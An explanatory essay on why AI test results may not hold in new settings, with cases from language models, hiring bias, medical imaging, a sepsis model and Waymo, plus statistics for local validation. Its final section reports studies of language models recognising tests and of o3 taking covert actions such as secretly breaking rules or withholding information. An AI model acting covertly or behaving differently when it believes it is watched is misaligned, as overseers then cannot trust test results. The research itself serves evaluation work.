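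Differences in data quality between groups cannot alone explain the average loss rate of 88%. WildChat includes replies from several OpenAI models, and some groups may have used better ones, which would make their data better to train on. But the study tested every pair of user types in both directions. If one group's data were better in general, the copy trained on them would win on both groups' prompts, and the average loss rate could not exceed 50%. Most copies therefore had a real advantage on prompts from their own group. Part of this advantage may come from heavy users who send nearly the same prompt many times, since removing exact overlaps would leave these near-duplicates in the data.

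A measure called MAUVE, which is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones, averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places. These shifts are far larger than swapping a name or a separator. People in another place may ask for different things, so there are no pairs of equivalent prompts whose answers should match. A model could pass every rewording test and still do poorly on a kind of request that was rare in its training data.

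Seegmiller and Preum used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each trained on data from a narrow group of users. Their results apply best to a company that trains a small model on its own customers' requests. A large general model is trained on many more kinds of prompt, so its performance may drop less when its users change.

### The same CV under another name

Changing a person's name should not affect how a language model solves a maths problem or screens a job application, but in job screening a failure can be discrimination. The tester gives the model a CV and a job description and asks whether to interview the candidate, then asks again after changing only the name, for example from one more common among white Americans to one more common among Black Americans.

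Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models that looked even-handed on simple hiring prompts became biased when the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked on the simple prompts, did not reliably prevent this bias.

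The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The models also inferred candidates' race from other details in a CV, such as which college they had attended, so removing names from applications would not guarantee equal treatment.

A simple prompt can hide a model's preference for one group just by setting a low bar for interviews. Suppose the model scores each candidate, the scores follow a normal distribution, and one group's names raise the score by a fifth of a standard deviation. The table shows how many candidates from each group would get an interview at three cut-offs.

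| Cut-off | Other group | Favoured group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 points |
| Middling | 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| Strict | 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 points |

The preference is the same in each row, but a test with the lenient cut-off would need thousands of CVs to detect it. With the strict cut-off, the favoured group gets 40% more interviews. The cut-off's effect is only one possible reason why realistic details matter. A description of a company's culture may change which qualities the model selects for, and a model may identify a bare prompt as a test of bias.

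Like equal accuracies, equal interview rates can hide individual changes. For example, a model might prefer women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, and these preferences could cancel out in the overall rates. An employer should therefore count how many decisions change with the name, as well as comparing the overall rates, and should run the test with its own prompts, job descriptions and cut-off.

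## Do test results hold when a system is used somewhere new?

Many organisations rely on tests that someone else ran elsewhere. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays, for example, may have only the developer's test results, which come from other hospitals' patients and scanners. Some of the best evidence on how well such results hold elsewhere comes from medicine, because researchers have tested the same models at several hospitals.

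### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, and kept Indiana's for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with signs of pneumonia higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

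| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did worse at each other's hospital than at their own. The third scored 0.815 in Indiana and no higher than 0.805 at either of its own hospitals, so it did at least as well in Indiana. Its score of 0.931 on the pooled test is misleading, because comparing it with the Indiana score makes this network seem to have the largest drop of the three.

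The pooled score is so high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. At those rates, if we pair a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all these pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of those right by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86, even though it uses no information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

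A network can easily learn such a rule. Another network in the study identified which hospital an X-ray came from for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit the difference between hospitals, the team built training sets that all had a 5% pneumonia rate overall but divided the cases differently between Mount Sinai and NIH. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Using the difference between hospitals clearly raised the pooled score and probably lowered the Indiana score. The second effect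 is less certain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each of its scores has a margin of error of about 0.09.

### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version is a logistic regression and the second is a set of decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but buyers of neural networks also have to judge a model from someone else's tests.

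In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

The two tests differed in more than the hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Discarding those scores makes the task harder, because the model's first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often already suspect an infection in patients on antibiotics. The drop in AUC therefore reflects both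 a change of hospital and a change in what the model had to predict.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, separated the two by applying one definition to 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The first version's AUC still varied from 0.65 to 0.84, so the place matters even when the definition stays the same. The second version did better everywhere, after each system had adjusted it to its own past patients:

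| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

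AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't show that cut-offs differ between sites. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

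The last row shows cases that the other figures leave out. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could not have warned anyone about them.

Using a model can also change the data later used to test it. The study counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so some alerts could look correct partly because staff responded to them. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small, although the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

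### Equal error rates at one hospital

A developer can train a model to make errors equally often for different groups of patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds elsewhere, using 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. They measured how much the rate of errors most likely to delay treatment differed between two groups, such as older and younger patients. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several correction methods, including minimising the worst group's error, shrank the gaps on other Boston X-rays with little loss of AUC.

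The team then ran the networks on X-rays from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere too, although Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later found large subsets of X-rays on which better networks did worse. Fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict. For fluid around the lungs, the age gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, the correlation for gaps by sex and race was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one. The corrections therefore carried over in some cases, but a buyer could not have told which from the Boston results. The findings on race rest on a single outside collection, because the others did not record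 race.

When a network is used somewhere new, its error rate can rise for everyone but rise more for some groups than others. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate there. On X-rays from Boston, this rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women.

Yang and colleagues found that the networks that were fairest outside Boston were often those whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race. Choosing networks this way worked better on average than choosing those with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The comparison covered 42 combinations of data set, diagnosis and patient group, and a rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The team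 apparently treated 1,000 random resamples of the same results as new data.

Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, says in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should thoroughly test outside models on their own data. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require such external tests for clinical AI.

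Developers often don't supply this evidence either. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models. The most common evidence, presented for 33.3%, was similar performance on several data sets, but it is usually unclear how those data sets are related, so they may share the same shortcuts. Only 9.8% had a test on data from external sites, and 5.9% had a test on shifted data. These figures cover only the evidence that developers presented, so a model with no reported test may still be robust, but a hospital has no way to know.

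Xian and colleagues recommend listing in advance the changes that matter for a particular use. Their example list, for a program that writes reports on MRI scans, includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults, and pictures that are not MRI scans. Such a list shows what the developer has tested, though it can include only changes that someone has thought of.

### A good safety record and a closed freeway

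Waymo's driverless taxis had a strong safety record when California banned them from its freeways in November 2026. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and there were no collisions. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in all its cities.

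Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The freeway incidents don't contradict this, because the figures cover different things:

| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 82% fewer injury crashes | More than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026 | Freeways, crashes without injuries, dangerous mistakes without a crash |
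| 68% fewer crashes overall | About 50 million miles, in a study by an insurers' institute | Most of the miles in Waymo's own analysis |
| November incidents | Two kinds of event on Californian freeways | How many closures and police stops the cars handled correctly |

Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* ("Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes") confirms that the comparison excludes freeways. It also notes that the cities have almost no snow and that Waymo could not adjust for every difference, such as the time of day. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the insurers' study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for human drivers, which supports the claim that the cars crash less often.

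Even if the 82% reduction had included freeways, it could have hidden a serious weakness at construction sites. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If one mile in 10,000 ran past a construction closure, the cars would have driven 27,000 miles near closures. If they had 50 more injury crashes there, they would have an injury crash once every 540 miles near closures, but the overall reduction would still be 77%.

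The incidents also do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because there is no count of the closures they passed safely and no human rate to compare with. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

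The problem also continued after Waymo tried to fix it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar failures in the spring, after which Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Waymo presumably tested the correction before the cars went back, but they drove into a construction zone again in November. Earlier problems with flooded streets and stopped school buses also involved situations that are rare in ordinary driving.

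Researchers can create such a gap by keeping unusual scenes out of training. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) did this with public driving data from Waymo, using research models that predict where road users will go (not Waymo's own system). In one test, the team held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, such as cars that don't affect the driver's decisions, and deleted those road users from the held-out scenes, which ideally would not affect the predictions. The four main models' errors in predicting final positions rose by 21% to 27%, compared with about 1% or less when the team split the scenes at random.

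The deletions probably don't explain the whole rise. A fifth, very simple model received no information about other road users, so deleting some could not affect it, but its error still rose by 12%. The held-out scenes must also have been harder to predict for other reasons.

### Why passing every test is not enough

No finite set of tests can certify a system for an unknown environment, even if Waymo added construction closures to its tests or a hospital added more scanners. For any model f that passes every test, one can define another model g that gives the same answer on every tested input and a different answer on every other input. Both models have the same test results, so the results cannot show which one a buyer has.

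Nobody would build g on purpose, but ordinary training can produce a milder version of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that did equally well on held-out data performed differently from one another on stress tests.

To infer anything about untested inputs, one has to assume some link between the old environment and the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) made such a link precise for yes-or-no tasks in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all the networks of one design. For every classifier h in H,

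ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ,

where ε is the error rate in each environment. The three terms on the right need different data:

- ε_old(h) is the ordinary test error, which requires labelled data from the old environment.
- ½ d is the largest difference between the two environments in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. Estimating it requires inputs from both environments but no labels.
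- λ is the smallest value of ε_old(h*) + ε_new(h*) that any single classifier h* in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well in both environments. Measuring it requires labels from the new environment.

The overnight swap of the labels "cat" and "dog" shows why λ matters. A classifier that was perfect before the swap has ε_old = 0, and d = 0 because the pictures are the same, but it is now wrong every time. Any classifier is right about each picture either before or after the swap, but not both, so its two error rates add up to 1. Therefore λ = 1, and the bound correctly allows for 100% error. Without new labels, a developer would see only the two zeros and might conclude that the classifier was safe to use.

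The bound can also be useless when λ is small. Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones almost perfectly. It disagrees with a classifier that always answers "not NIH" on almost every NIH X-ray and almost no Mount Sinai X-ray, so if both classifiers belong to H, ½ d is at least 0.999. The bound then guarantees only that the error at the new hospital is at most about 100%, but the pneumonia networks lost between 0.05 and 0.09 of AUC when moved between these hospitals. A large measured difference between two places is therefore not a good estimate of how much a network's performance will drop.

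### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital usually has plenty of its own X-rays but few reliable labels for them. Several methods are designed to estimate a network's accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone, and one of the most successful uses the agreement between networks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that where networks show accuracy on the line, the rate at which pairs of them give the same answer also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to predict accuracy.

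For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the old data and 80% of the new, and another pair agrees on 80% and 67%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.33. A network with 85% accuracy on the old data should then have about 73% on the new. In practice one would use many more pairs.

*ODP-Bench* compared the agreement method with nine others on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained networks. It measured how well each method ranked the networks by their true accuracy. Agreement did very well on distorted pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C, and on some natural shifts, with 0.97 on ObjectNet and above 0.99 on ImageNet-V2. But *ODP-Bench* concludes that current methods generally fail on natural shifts. The 16 data sets with the lowest average results include camera traps, Camelyon17's tissue images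 and a set of chest X-rays, and none of the 16 uses artificial distortions such as noise or blur.

None of these methods can detect from unlabelled inputs that the correct answers have changed, which is the weakness that λ exposes. The benchmark's results fit this. Nearly all the methods did well on NICO++, where the pictures differ in background, and its makers suggest that this is because the shift there is mostly in the inputs, P(X). Agreement can also mislead if networks share a shortcut. If they all recognise collapsed lungs by the chest tube used to treat them, they will wrongly agree that a patient with an untreated collapsed lung is healthy.

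A hospital also can't tell from an accurate ranking whether the best network is good enough. The methods are more useful for choosing among many networks or deciding where to spend a limited labeling budget.

### Testing at the new site

The most direct solution is local validation: testing the system on a labelled random sample from the place where people will use it. This measures ε_new itself, so it requires no assumption about how the old and new environments are related. The remaining uncertainty comes from the sample's limited size.

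Suppose a system has a failure rate p and the tester sees no failures in n independent trials. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% limit |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%. A single failure in the 300 would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%.

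The limit applies only to the population the tester sampled. If 30 of the 300 patients were children, the limit for children is 9.5%. The limit is even higher for rare conditions. At MetroHealth, where 2.2% of visits involved sepsis, a random sample of 300 would include about seven cases. Even if the model caught all seven, it might miss up to 35% of sepsis cases overall. A hospital would need nearly 14,000 visits to expect 300 cases, or it could sample sepsis cases separately to measure how many the model misses.

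The trials must also be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient provide much less information than X-rays of ten patients, and the three Waymo cars that entered the same construction zone do not count as three independent failures. If the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients, the old sample no longer represents the X-rays it takes.

Testers can often try a system in a new place before anyone there depends on it. A hospital can run a sepsis model and record its scores without showing them to staff, so that alerts cannot influence doctors' orders. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but their hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. Waymo has continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can take over if a car makes a mistake.

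### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That is a reasonable assumption for an X-ray network, but a language model may recognise a test from its wording or an implausible situation, and change its behaviour.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both sources to classify. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both were better at recognising tests in transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than in ordinary chats. The study asked the models directly, so it doesn't show how often they make this distinction unprompted or whether it affects their behaviour.

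Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI and other organisations trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. The scenarios were also artificial, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often o3 acted covertly in normal use. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies.

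Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the cases it believes to be real and never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 1%. Running more trials would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real use and by checking a sample of what the model does after release.
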